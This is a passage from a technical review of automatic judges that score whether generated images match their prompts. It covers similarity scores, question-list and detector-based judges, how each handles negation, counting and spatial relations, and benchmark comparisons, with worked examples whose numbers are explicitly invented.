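Annotators may also estimate large numbers instead of counting, especially late in a long session, but this prediction is untested. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025), five people judged whether at least one of four images had the right number of objects, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.58. That is low for a question that should have a definite answer, but poor estimates, miscounts and half-formed objects could all explain it. Response times would help to separate these explanations, because people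 who count need longer for twelve candles than for six, while people who estimate take about the same time for both.

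## How automatic judges compute a faithfulness score

Suppose an image matches the prompt "a wooden table with three cups and a spoon to the left of the cups", except that the spoon is to the right of the cups. A person who notices the spoon will reject the image. The four kinds of automatic judge can give it very different scores because they work differently. All the scores, probabilities and measurements for this image are made up to show the arithmetic.

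### Similarity scores

The vectors that CLIPScore compares are lists of several hundred numbers, one from a text network and one from an image network. The score is the cosine of the angle between the text vector t and the image vector v:

cos(t, v) = (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₙvₙ) / (‖t‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖t‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

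This method can fail to distinguish descriptions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "spoon left of cups" and "cups left of spoon". If the text network just added up one vector for each word, the two phrases would have the same vector, and every image would match both equally well. CLIP does take word order into account, so its vectors for the two phrases differ a little, but the difference affects the score only if the image vector also reflects which object is on the left. It may not, because CLIP learned by matching images to captions, and recognising a spoon and cups is usually enough to pick the right caption for a photo of them from a set of unrelated captions. Ramos and colleagues therefore describe such models as "bag-of-words matchers".

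The image with the misplaced spoon might score 0.31 for the prompt and 0.32 for the same prompt with "right" instead of "left". That gap is too small to justify rejecting the image. A fixed pass mark doesn't work either. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is fairly low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a spoon mentioned at the end of a very long prompt might not affect the score at all.

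A similarity score is a single number, so it can't show which requirement failed or where. The way it works suggests that it will often be high for images or videos that have the right objects in the wrong arrangement. It generally agrees only weakly with human ratings. In the comparison by Ramos and colleagues, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.30 on TIFA160, 0.17 on GenAI-Bench and 0.06 on RichHF-18K.

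### Whole-prompt judges

VQAScore puts the entire prompt into one question for a vision-language model: "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer Yes or No." The score is the probability that the model gives to "yes":

score = P("yes" | image, question)

The model processes the words and the image together, so it can use the word "left" when it examines the spoon. Ramos and colleagues tested this ability with Winoground, a set of 400 examples that each have two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. A judge succeeds on an example if it scores both correct pairings of image and caption higher than both incorrect ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. VQAScore succeeded on 75.5% of the examples with Qwen3.5-27B as the vision-language model.

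Suppose the probability of "yes" for the image with the misplaced spoon is 0.55. The model might have failed to determine which side the spoon is on, or it might have located the spoon on the right but given the error little weight because the rest of the image matched. The score doesn't show which happened. The more requirements a prompt has, the less a single failure can affect the score.

Elfatairy and colleagues asked the same models about whole prompts and about one requirement at a time. Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.48 with whole prompts and 0.74 with separate questions. However, many of the prompts contained negation, while the separate questions were all affirmative, so the difference is not due only to the number of requirements.

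### Question-list judges

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For the "three" in "three cups", these might be "Are there three cups?" and "How many cups are there?", the second with 1 to 4 as possible answers. Another language model then answered the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA dropped any question on which the two models disagreed. A vision-language model answered the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the proportion it got right.

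Cho and colleagues found several faults in such lists of questions. Some questions combined two requirements, so a "no" to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle was red or that there wasn't one. Others repeated a requirement, which gave it extra weight. In a manual check of 30 prompts, only 65% of TIFA's questions were unique. The vision-language models could also give contradictory answers, for example that there was no motorcycle but that the motorcycle was blue.

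Their own method, DSG, has a language model split the prompt into the smallest claims that can be true or false, turn each claim into a yes/no question, and record which questions depend on others. In the same check, 97.5% of its questions were unique. This is what it might produce for the example, with made-up probabilities of "yes" for the image with the misplaced spoon:

| Claim | Question | Asked only if there is | P("yes") |
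|---|---|---|---|
| table | Is there a table? | | 0.99 |
| wooden, table | Is the table wooden? | a table | 0.97 |
| cups | Are there cups? | | 0.99 |
| three, cups | Are there three cups? | cups | 0.95 |
| spoon | Is there a spoon? | | 0.98 |
| left of, spoon, cups | Is the spoon to the left of the cups? | a spoon and cups | 0.10 |

If the model finds no cups, DSG skips the questions about their number and about the position of the spoon. An image with a wooden table and a spoon but no cups then scores 3 out of 6 if the judge counts the skipped questions as failures, or 3 out of 4 if it leaves them out. Leaving them out would let a generator avoid two possible failures by omitting the cups.

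Unlike the previous two kinds of judge, a question-list judge can show which requirement failed, although not where in the image the problem is. It can also miss errors that no question covers. The list above has no question about whether the cups are on the table, so an image with the cups on the floor could get full marks.

Splitting a prompt into claims can also lose how its parts relate. When Ramos and colleagues based questions on DSG's claims, 13% of the caption pairs in Winoground produced identical lists, so any image would score the same with either caption. Most of these judges also count "yes" as the right answer to every question, which is a problem when a prompt excludes something.

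### Combining the answers

TIFA and DSG originally used only the model's final answer, so a "yes" with a probability of 0.51 counted as much as one with 0.99. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Soft-TIFA, which uses the probability of the right answer instead. One version takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and the other takes the geometric mean, which for six questions is the sixth root of their product.

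Using probabilities instead of final answers can make a large difference. When Ramos and colleagues scored Winoground both ways with the same questions, the success rate was 64.8% with probabilities and 48.5% with final answers. One likely reason is that final answers often produce ties, which don't count as successes.

The next table compares ways of combining the six answers for three images. The first is the image with the misplaced spoon. The second is sharp and has the spoon correctly on the left, so the model gives 0.90 for the last question and the same probabilities as before for the rest. The third is also correct but blurred, so the model gives every requirement a probability of only 0.80.

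| Rule | Spoon on the right | Correct and sharp | Correct but blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "yes" answers | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| All must pass | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the unfaithful image above the blurred but faithful one, because five confident answers offset the failure. The geometric mean ranks the faithful image higher.

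Both means become less sensitive to a single failure as prompts get longer. If an image clearly meets 19 of a prompt's 20 requirements but scores 0.10 on the last, the arithmetic mean is about 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.89. The product would still be 0.10, but it penalises long prompts even when nothing is wrong, since twenty answers with a probability of 0.97 each multiply to only 0.54.

The all-must-pass rule matches the strict definition of faithfulness, but a single mistake by the judge can cause a faithful image to fail. If the judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about 40% of faithful images would fail for prompts with ten requirements.

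The scoring rule can greatly change how good a generator looks. In a study by Kamath and colleagues, human checkers found that the best generator met 85.3% of the individual requirements but fully satisfied only 35.8% of the prompts.

Kamath and colleagues measured the probability that each judge scores a randomly chosen fully correct image higher than a randomly chosen image with any error. With the same vision-language model behind every judge, it was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, 93.0% for Soft-TIFA with the arithmetic mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The test favoured the geometric mean because the human verdicts followed the all-must-pass rule. The prompts also came from templates, which guaranteed a question for every requirement. On GenAI-Bench, however, a whole-prompt judge was well ahead of a question-list judge.

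The geometric mean can produce a good ranking without estimating how many images are fully correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the average score was 44.6%, but people found only 31.0% of its images correct in every respect.

Ramos and colleagues average a whole-prompt score with a question-list score that allows "no" to be the right answer. On GenAI-Bench, the two scores differed on which item was better in 19% of pairs. The average matched human judgments better than either score alone, presumably because the two kinds of judge tend to make different mistakes.

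### Detector-based judges

A detector-based judge measures the picture instead of answering questions about it. The one that Elfatairy and colleagues built has four main steps:

1. An object detector finds the table, cups and spoon, and gives a confidence score for each detection.
2. A segmentation model traces the outline of each object.
3. If the prompt says "in front of" or "behind", another model estimates how close each part of the picture is to the camera.
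4. Fixed rules turn these measurements into verdicts.

To check that the table is wooden, the judge greys out everything else and uses a similarity model to compare what remains with "wooden", "metal", "plastic" and "glass". The basic method is the same as CLIPScore's, but greying out the rest of the picture keeps a wooden spoon elsewhere from affecting the result.

Every rule needs a threshold. The judge accepts that an object is present if the detector's confidence is at least 0.03, but counts a detection only if its confidence is at least 0.5. The low threshold helps it find faint objects, and the higher one keeps false detections out of the count. Suppose the detector reports four possible cups with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The judge would count three cups with a threshold of 0.5, two with 0.7 and four with 0.35.

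For "left" and "right", the judge compares the centres of two objects. Let Δx be how far the centre of the spoon is to the right of the centre of a cup, and Δy how far it is below, both in pixels. The judge reduces the horizontal distance by 7.5% of the objects' combined width, or to zero if the reduction is larger. It then divides the result by the straight-line distance between the centres:

d = sign(Δx) × max(|Δx| − 0.075 × combined width, 0) / √(Δx² + Δy²)

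The spoon is to the left if d is below −0.45 and to the right if it is above 0.45. If the spoon is 200 pixels to the right of the nearest cup and 50 pixels lower, and their combined width is 160 pixels, d is (200 − 12) / 206 = 0.91, so the spoon is to the right and the image fails.

Suppose the spoon lies in front of a cup, with the spoon's centre 20 pixels to the left of the cup's and 10 pixels lower. Then d is −(20 − 12) / 22.4, or about −0.36, which is not far enough from zero for the judge to report "left". If the vertical rule doesn't apply either, the pair is in what Elfatairy and colleagues call a dead zone. The judge reports no relation there, so a prompt that asks for the spoon on the left fails. Moving the spoon slightly or tracing its outline differently could easily change the measurement, so neither "left" nor "right" would be a safe verdict.

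For small objects that are far apart, the reduction hardly matters, and the threshold of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees from the horizontal. A spoon 60 degrees above the horizontal would still count as to the left, but one at 65 degrees would not. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because people's ratings of how well a spatial word fits fall gradually as the angle grows.

The rule also compares only two objects at a time, while the prompt mentions three cups. A spoon between the first and second cups is to the left of the middle of the group but not to the left of every cup, so the designer has to decide which of these "to the left of the cups" requires.

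The rule for depth becomes stricter as objects get farther apart in the picture. If two objects touch, their estimated closeness to the camera must differ by at least 5% of the range in the whole image. If the gap between them equals their average radius, the difference must be at least 15%. If the difference is too small, the judge reports neither "in front of" nor "behind".

Elfatairy and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit human verdicts on 140 images. With the same detector and outlines, agreement with those verdicts rose from 81.3% under an earlier set of relation rules to 88.5% under the final set. The 600 images they used to compare their judge with others included these 140, so the overall result may be slightly too favourable.

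A detector-based judge can show exactly which object or measurement caused a failure. It is likely to make errors when the detector doesn't recognise an object or when a scene doesn't fit the rules. Elfatairy and colleagues' version covers 79 kinds of object and can't check actions such as holding.

GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 prompts with a detector-based judge, shows both problems. Kamath and colleagues note that it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. Its detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and the benchmark has become less reliable as generators have changed. When it was new, GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of images. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, people accepted 93.1% of the images but GenEval accepted only 75.4%.

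### Cost, and what researchers use in 2026

Ramos and colleagues timed three judges on GenAI-Bench with the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B:

| Judge | Average runs of the model per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 1 | 0.10 s |
| Soft-TIFA | 6.5 | 0.36 s |
| DSG | 9.8 | 0.38 s |

Most of the extra time is spent writing the questions, so it matters less when a researcher scores many images for one prompt and can reuse them. CLIPScore should take less compute than all three because it runs two much smaller networks only once each.

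Elfatairy and colleagues timed their detector-based judge on different hardware and without batching images, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table. Their judge took 0.78 seconds per image and used 6.3 GiB of graphics memory. Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.49 seconds to answer a ready-made list of questions but used 16.8 GiB, and Qwen3-VL-32B took 0.99 seconds and used 62.8 GiB. The detector runs once regardless of the number of requirements, whereas a question-list judge must answer a separate question for each.

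TIFA, DSG and VQAScore originally ran on models that are now old, but researchers can keep the method and replace the model, which usually helps but not always. When Ramos and colleagues gave VQAScore a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, its rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on GenAI-Bench but fell from 0.70 to 0.66 on TIFA160.

Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less with people about images from generators that were released after its vision-language model. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, possibly because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar kinds of image.

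In 2026, researchers often report scores from several judges. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a November 2026 paper on training image generators, uses both versions of Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B and has a second model, InternVL3.5-38B, answer the same questions. It also uses GenEval with its original detector, despite the errors Kamath and colleagues had found.

The second model is a useful check because a score, and the conclusion drawn from it, can depend heavily on which model answers the questions. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used ten questions for each prompt and included "none of the above" among the answers so that the model wouldn't have to guess. It tested whether images improved when a language model without special training rewrote the prompts first. With Gemini answering the questions, rewriting lowered the average score from 62.1% to 59.7%.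 With GPT-4o, the score rose from 60.3% to 61.3%, and with Qwen3-VL, from 64.4% to 70.8%.

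## Tests of automatic judges on negated descriptions

An image generator given the prompt "a wooden table with three cups and no spoon" may add a spoon because the prompt mentions one. A judge that overlooks the "no" will score the image higher for including the spoon. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that some widely used judges make this error, sometimes even when the underlying model can detect the spoon.

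### Similarity scores and the word "no"

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, introduced NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 test items that use photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task, a model has to pick the right description of an image from four. The descriptions follow three patterns:

- affirmative: "This image includes A"
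- negative: "This image does not include B"
- mixed: "This image includes A but not B"

The wrong options mention something that is missing from the image or deny something that is there. Random guessing would get 25% right.

Most of the CLIP-type models did little better than guessing, and the best result was 39%, for the original CLIP on one set of photographs. On another set, CLIP picked the right description 82% of the time when it was affirmative but only 3% of the time when it was negative, which is much worse than guessing. This suggests that the model ignores the word "not". A model that does so will match "This image does not include a person" more closely to a photograph of a person than to one without people, and will therefore score false denials higher than true ones.

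Alhamoud and colleagues also found that CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negative captions about the same object overlapped. Larger versions of CLIP were no better at the task. ConCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained on negation, separated the two kinds of caption, but its vectors for negative captions were nearly the same whatever object the captions mentioned. Training CLIP on millions of more varied captions with negations raised its accuracy on the first set of photographs from 39% to 54%.

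LLaVA, an early vision-language model, did much better than CLIP even though it uses CLIP's vision encoder. This suggests that CLIP's main weakness is in how it encodes the sentence, not in what it extracts from the image. CLIP had similar trouble with videos, choosing the right description, such as one of people riding but not walking, 32% of the time.

CLIPScore has the same weakness with generated images. Elfatairy and colleagues compared its rankings with people's and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.39 for prompts with one positive requirement and −0.01 for prompts with one negated requirement. Preference reward models also did worse on the negated prompts.

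### The fixed-yes assumption

Question-list judges have a different problem, because the right answer to some questions, such as "Is there a spoon?" for the table prompt, is "no". TIFA took the right answers from the prompt, but DSG and Soft-TIFA simplified the method by treating "yes" as the right answer to every question. Ramos and colleagues call this the fixed-yes assumption.

Suppose the vision-language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 when there is no spoon in the image and 0.96 when there is one. Both answers are correct, but Soft-TIFA uses the probability of "yes" as the score, so it penalises the faithful image, which has no spoon. If the prompt's other five questions each score 0.97, adding a spoon raises the average from 0.82 to 0.97. The geometric mean usually deals better with a single failure, but here it penalises the faithful image more, giving it only 0.59.

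DEPICT, the method that Ramos and colleagues published in October 2026, has the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The score for the question is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = P(yes | image) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) × P(no | prompt)

From the prompt alone, the model should be fairly sure that there is no spoon. Say it gives "yes" 0.02 and "no" 0.98. These are the scores for the two images:

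| | No spoon in the image | Spoon in the image |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) from the image | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Fixed-yes score | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Agreement score | 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93 | 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.98 = 0.06 |

DEPICT then takes a weighted average over the questions. Each question's weight is the difference between the prompt's probabilities of "yes" and "no", which is 0.96 for the spoon question. A question that the prompt doesn't settle, such as whether there is a window behind the table, gets a weight close to zero. Finally, DEPICT averages the result with a whole-prompt score.

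Ramos and colleagues tested the judges on 5,914 photographs from NegBench, with Qwen3.5-27B as the vision-language model throughout. Each judge scored the four descriptions of a photograph separately, and the highest score counted as its choice. These are the percentages of correct choices, overall and by the type of the right description:

| Judge | All | Affirmative | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
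| Soft-TIFA | 19.1 | 48.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| DSG | 34.7 | 73.1 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| VQAScore | 84.7 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 81.0 |
| Agreement rule alone | 88.3 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| DEPICT | 86.9 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 84.3 |

Soft-TIFA and the agreement rule used the same questions and the same model, so the difference between 19.1% and 88.3% comes from the scoring. Soft-TIFA made many mistakes even when the right description was affirmative, because some of the wrong options falsely denied that something was present. For a photograph of a person, the description "There is no person" leads to the question "Is there a person?", and Soft-TIFA gives the false description a high score because the answer is "yes".

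DSG's method of splitting descriptions into claims also fails on many negative descriptions. When Ramos and colleagues used it, 47% of the negative descriptions produced no claims, and so no questions. Using a better model doesn't fix either problem. With any of five other models, neither DSG nor Soft-TIFA chose correctly more than 23% of the time when the right description was negative.

The agreement rule depends on the model working out the right answer from the prompt, but mistakes at this step seem to be a minor source of error. About 98% of these answers were right on the negative and mixed descriptions that the researchers could analyse automatically. Errors about the image are harder to avoid. In one example, the model correctly inferred from the description that there should be no bottle, but wrongly detected one in the photograph. Because the same model answers from both the prompt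 and the image, it can also make the same mistake twice, which the rule counts as agreement.

### How good correlations hid the fault

Soft-TIFA's scores agree well with some sets of human ratings. These are its rank correlations (Spearman's rho) with them, next to those of the other judges, again with Qwen3.5-27B:

| Judge | TIFA160 | GenAI-Bench, basic prompts | GenAI-Bench, prompts with negation |
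|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| DSG | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| VQAScore | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| DEPICT | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

On TIFA160, the agreement rule alone also reached 0.76, so the test could not distinguish a judge that gets 88% of the NegBench items right from one that gets 19%. Only 0.1% of the questions about TIFA160 prompts had "no" as the right answer, compared with 3% for GenAI-Bench and 35% for NegBench.

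The fault also explains much of the large gap between Soft-TIFA and VQAScore on GenAI-Bench as a whole. When Ramos and colleagues kept Soft-TIFA's questions but switched to the agreement rule, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.67, close to VQAScore's 0.70.

The fixed-yes assumption is harmless when every prompt asks only for things to be present, but it makes Soft-TIFA, which researchers still use, unsuitable for prompts with "no" or "without".

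### Whole prompts, positive questions and negated questions

Rewording the question as "Is the table free of spoons?" makes "yes" the right answer and so keeps the fixed-yes assumption, but it works only if the model understands negated questions, and many models don't. According to *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025), two older models often gave inconsistent answers to questions like "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. *NegVQA* (2025) found serious weaknesses with negation in 20 vision-language models. As models got larger, performance first fell and then rose.

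Elfatairy and colleagues measured how much wording affects a judge. Their test set, NegT2IBench, appeared in October 2026 and has 4,800 prompts about colour, material and four kinds of relation: direction, distance, size and depth. Each prompt makes up to two positive and up to two negated statements. Prompts can be compared in matched pairs, such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a non-red cup". Within a category, prompts with the same number of statements also name the same number of objects, so complexity does not explain any difference between them. A language model chose combinations that could plausibly appear, so that each negation would rule out a real possibility. All the named objects must still be in the image.

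The test of judges used labels for 600 generated images from 36 annotators, three per image. The annotators answered a separate question about each object and each statement. Every question was in positive form, so the right answer about a negated statement was "no". An image passed if the majority answered every question correctly, and 34% of the images passed.

Each vision-language model then judged the images in three ways. It answered one question about the whole prompt, or the same positive questions as the annotators, or those questions with the negated statements in negated form ("Is the bench non-wooden?"). With separate questions, the judge knew which answers should be "no", so the fixed-yes assumption played no part. These are the kappas with the annotators' majority verdict, multiplied by 100:

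| Judge | Whole prompt | Positive questions | Negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| VQAScore with its original model | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 |

The detector-based judge reached 72.0, about as good as the best vision-language model. It was more lenient, passing 46 images that people had rejected, while Qwen3-VL-32B passed 32 when asked positive questions. One annotator scored against the other two reached 65.6, although that is a harder comparison.

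The negated wording lowered kappa for all eight vision-language models in the study, although only the questions about negated statements had changed. The answers to "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?" should be opposite. Qwen3-VL-32B gave opposite answers 77.5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 40.7%.

The errors on the negated statements show what goes wrong:

| Judge and wording | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
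|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, positive question | 19% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, negated question | 15% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, positive question | 29% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, negated question | 9% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, positive question | 8% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, negated question | 74% | 4% |
| Detector-based judge | 24% | 20% |

When asked negated questions, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted almost two-thirds of the statements that the image violated. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to answer "no" to both versions of a question, so it rejected most images that had correctly left something out. Using either judge to train a generator would give the generator poor feedback about negation.

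The comparison slightly favours positive questions, because the annotators answered those but not the negated versions. If a bench has a wooden seat and metal legs, people might call it wooden when asked one way and non-wooden when asked the other. "Non-wooden" is also unusual, and models might do better with more natural wording. But borderline cases are unlikely to explain why a model would answer "no" to both questions so often.

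The detector-based judge also had an advantage, because its thresholds were set using 140 of the 600 images, but this seems to have made little difference. Its overall results imply that it agreed with people on about 87% of the other 460 images, compared with 88.5% of those 140.

### Why whole-prompt judges did well in one test and badly in the other

Asking about the whole prompt gave good results in Ramos and colleagues' test (84.7% correct) and poor ones in Elfatairy and colleagues' (a kappa of 48.2 at best for the Qwen models). The two results seem to conflict, but the tasks were very different:

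| | NegBench, as Ramos and colleagues used it | NegT2IBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | choose the best of four descriptions | pass or fail one image |
| Images | photographs | generated images |
| What the negation applies to | whether an object is present | colour, material or a relation |
| Average number of questions | 1.9 per description | 4.7 per image |

A model can choose correctly among four descriptions by giving the right one the highest score, even if that score is 0.3, but to pass an image it has to give "yes" a probability above 0.5. Qwen3-VL-32B's results on NegT2IBench suggest that this threshold affects how often a model agrees with people. When it judged whole prompts, its pass/fail verdicts matched people's on only 73.5% of images, but it scored 87.5% on a measure of how well it ordered pairs of images.

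The number of requirements in a prompt seems to affect how well automatic judges agree with people more than negation does. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between Qwen3-VL-32B's whole-prompt scores and human scores was 0.46 for prompts with one positive statement, 0.57 for one negated statement, and 0.30 for two of each. Each figure comes from only 70 to 90 images, so these estimates are imprecise. But six of the eight models had a higher correlation for one negated statement than for one positive statement, which would be surprising if negation were the main obstacle.

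Relations are also harder to judge than colours. Qwen3-VL-32B's whole-prompt correlation was 0.70 for colour prompts and between 0.38 and 0.48 for the four kinds of relation. NegBench's photograph items mostly test which objects are present, which is easier to check.

The choice of model may also explain some of the difference. Ramos and colleagues also ran VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from the family that Elfatairy and colleagues used. With this model, VQAScore chose correctly 50% of the time when the right description was negative, compared with 84% with Qwen3.5-27B.

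Neither group ran the other's test, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes, but the results are compatible. A good model can usually handle a short description with one simple negation if it only has to rank the options. For a yes/no verdict on a prompt with several requirements, it is safer to ask a positive question about each requirement and work out which answers should be "no". The agreement rule and the best version of Elfatairy and colleagues' question-list judges both do this.

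### Comparison with people

Asking a model "Is there a spoon?" and expecting "no" resembles the positive-first procedure, in which people test a sentence without its negation and then reverse the answer. When a model judges the whole prompt at once or answers a negated question, the test doesn't control how it processes the "not".

People who use the positive-first procedure have to reverse the answer in their heads, which takes time and probably causes some of their mistakes. A question-list judge is only analogous, because a line of code compares the model's answer with the expected one. This comparison takes almost no time and goes wrong only if the expected answer is wrong.

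People can also change their procedure, especially if they have time to prepare, whereas a question-list judge always follows the one its designer chose. When a model answers "Is the bench non-wooden?", its yes or no doesn't show whether it looked for wood and reversed the answer, looked for metal or plastic, or ignored the "non-".

The models also make different mistakes from people. Clark and Chase's participants were more likely to reject a true negative sentence than to accept a false one. When given negated questions, Qwen3-VL-8B mostly accepted false statements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, like the participants, tended to reject true ones, but it did so 74% of the time, compared with 17% for the participants. These error rates aren't comparable, because the participants judged simple drawings under time pressure. But the two models have opposite tendencies, so they can't both be making mistakes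 for the same reasons as people.

### How often generators draw what the prompt rules out

Elfatairy and colleagues used their detector-based judge to test 11 versions of image generators on all 4,800 prompts, with four images per prompt. These are the percentages of correct images for five of them:

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 |
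| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 |

Nine of the 11 generators did worse with the negated statement, by an average of 23 points. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator that did badly at almost everything. When the prompt had two positive and two negated statements, no generator got more than 8.4% of images right. In 41.5% of the failed statements across the whole test, the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

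Colour had the largest drop, from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". A generator that ignored "non-red" would probably have done better, because cups come in many colours. Mentioning a colour apparently makes the generator more likely to use it.

The judge's errors could explain only a small part of the overall drop. Based on its error rates, it passed about 50% of the negated statements in the 600 labelled images, while people passed 53%. It passed about 85% of the positive items, which include questions about whether objects are present, while people passed about 83%. Together, these biases would make negation look about five points worse than it is.

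For some relations, though, the judge makes negation look easier than it is, because it counts ambiguous measurements in favour of a negated statement. Of the negated statements about relations that passed, 19% passed only because the judge couldn't establish any relation. The share was 55.5% for depth, 9.2% for direction and 2.9% for size. The high share for depth largely explains why it was the only category in which generators did better with negated statements (44.0%) than with positive ones (41.7%).

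A generator can also satisfy a negated statement by chance, and how often this happens is unknown. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest adding prompts that leave out the property, such as "a photo of a cup", to see how often the cup is red when the prompt doesn't mention red. Janus-Pro-7B's accuracy barely fell when the statement became negative, but this small drop should be compared with other generators' drops cautiously, because the model got only 55.2% of the positive prompts right and so had less room to fall.

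NegT2IBench is limited to objects that its detector recognises, and none of its prompts rule out a whole object, as "no spoon" does. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts, along with negated attributes and relations, in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They generated one image from a positive prompt and one from its negated counterpart, then measured how strongly each image showed the positive concept. Their judge combined CLIP, an older vision-language model and an object detector. The difference between the two measurements would be 1 for a generator that always followed the prompt and 0 for one that ignored negation.

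The best of three generators with downloadable weights scored 0.038. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, about three and a half times the average of those three. The low scores are partly due to the judge. CLIP alone gave differences of at most 0.004 for the three downloadable generators, as we would expect from a similarity score that mainly reflects the whole scene.

Annotators also checked 600 pairs of images from two of the downloadable generators. They saw the unwanted concept in 87% of the images from negated prompts, close to the judge's 85%. However, they classed 6.2% of the pairs as clear successes, compared with the judge's 0.5%. Agreement among the annotators was also low (alpha = 0.38). The evidence that these generators usually fail to remove the concept is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact success rate.

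Annotators found only 3 of the 600 pairs in which the generator did the reverse of what the prompt asked, leaving the concept out of the first image and putting it in the second. The three downloadable generators did best when the negated prompt used a familiar opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 on these prompts and 0.027 on prompts with separate negative words, such as "no streetlights". One likely reason is that "dirty" describes something the generator can draw, while "no streetlights" names only what to leave out.

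## Tests of automatic judges on counts, quantifiers and spatial relations

The cleanest way to test a judge is to change one detail and keep everything else the same. For example, a picture of three cups could be paired with "three cups" and then "four cups", or a picture of a kite over a tree with "the kite is above the tree" and then "the tree is above the kite". A judge that always answers "yes" would get half of these right, so accuracy should be measured separately for true and false descriptions. Few tests of number or spatial relations change only one detail. Most counting tests require the judge to give the number of objects, and the largest recent test of spatial relations uses different questions for its "yes" and "no" answers.

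### How far models can count

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine vision-language models to count dots on a plain background and objects in photographs. For the dots, they estimated the largest number up to which a model gave the exact answer at least 80% of the time. These are the results for seven of the models when they answered with a number alone:

| Model | Dots, exact up to | Photos of 2–10 objects, exact | Photos of 8–80 objects, exact |
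|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |

Some of the dot figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, runs from 6 to 50). But the photographs were clearly harder than the dots for the strongest models. These models counted exactly right in only about 20% of photographs with 61 to 80 objects.

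The result for Qwen3-VL-8B matters because researchers often use the model as a judge. Soft-TIFA uses it in GenEval 2, where prompts ask for two to seven of an object. The larger numbers in that range are at the limit of what the model can count reliably, even when the objects are dots.

The models in the study only had to give a number, whereas a judge has to decide whether an image matches its prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a cake with twelve candles, and the judge counts the candles in the image to check. If it tends to miss one, it will reject a cake with twelve candles and accept one with thirteen. This mistake is realistic, because all the models in the study mostly under-counted beyond their reliable range. A direct question such as "Are there twelve candles?" might produce different errors.

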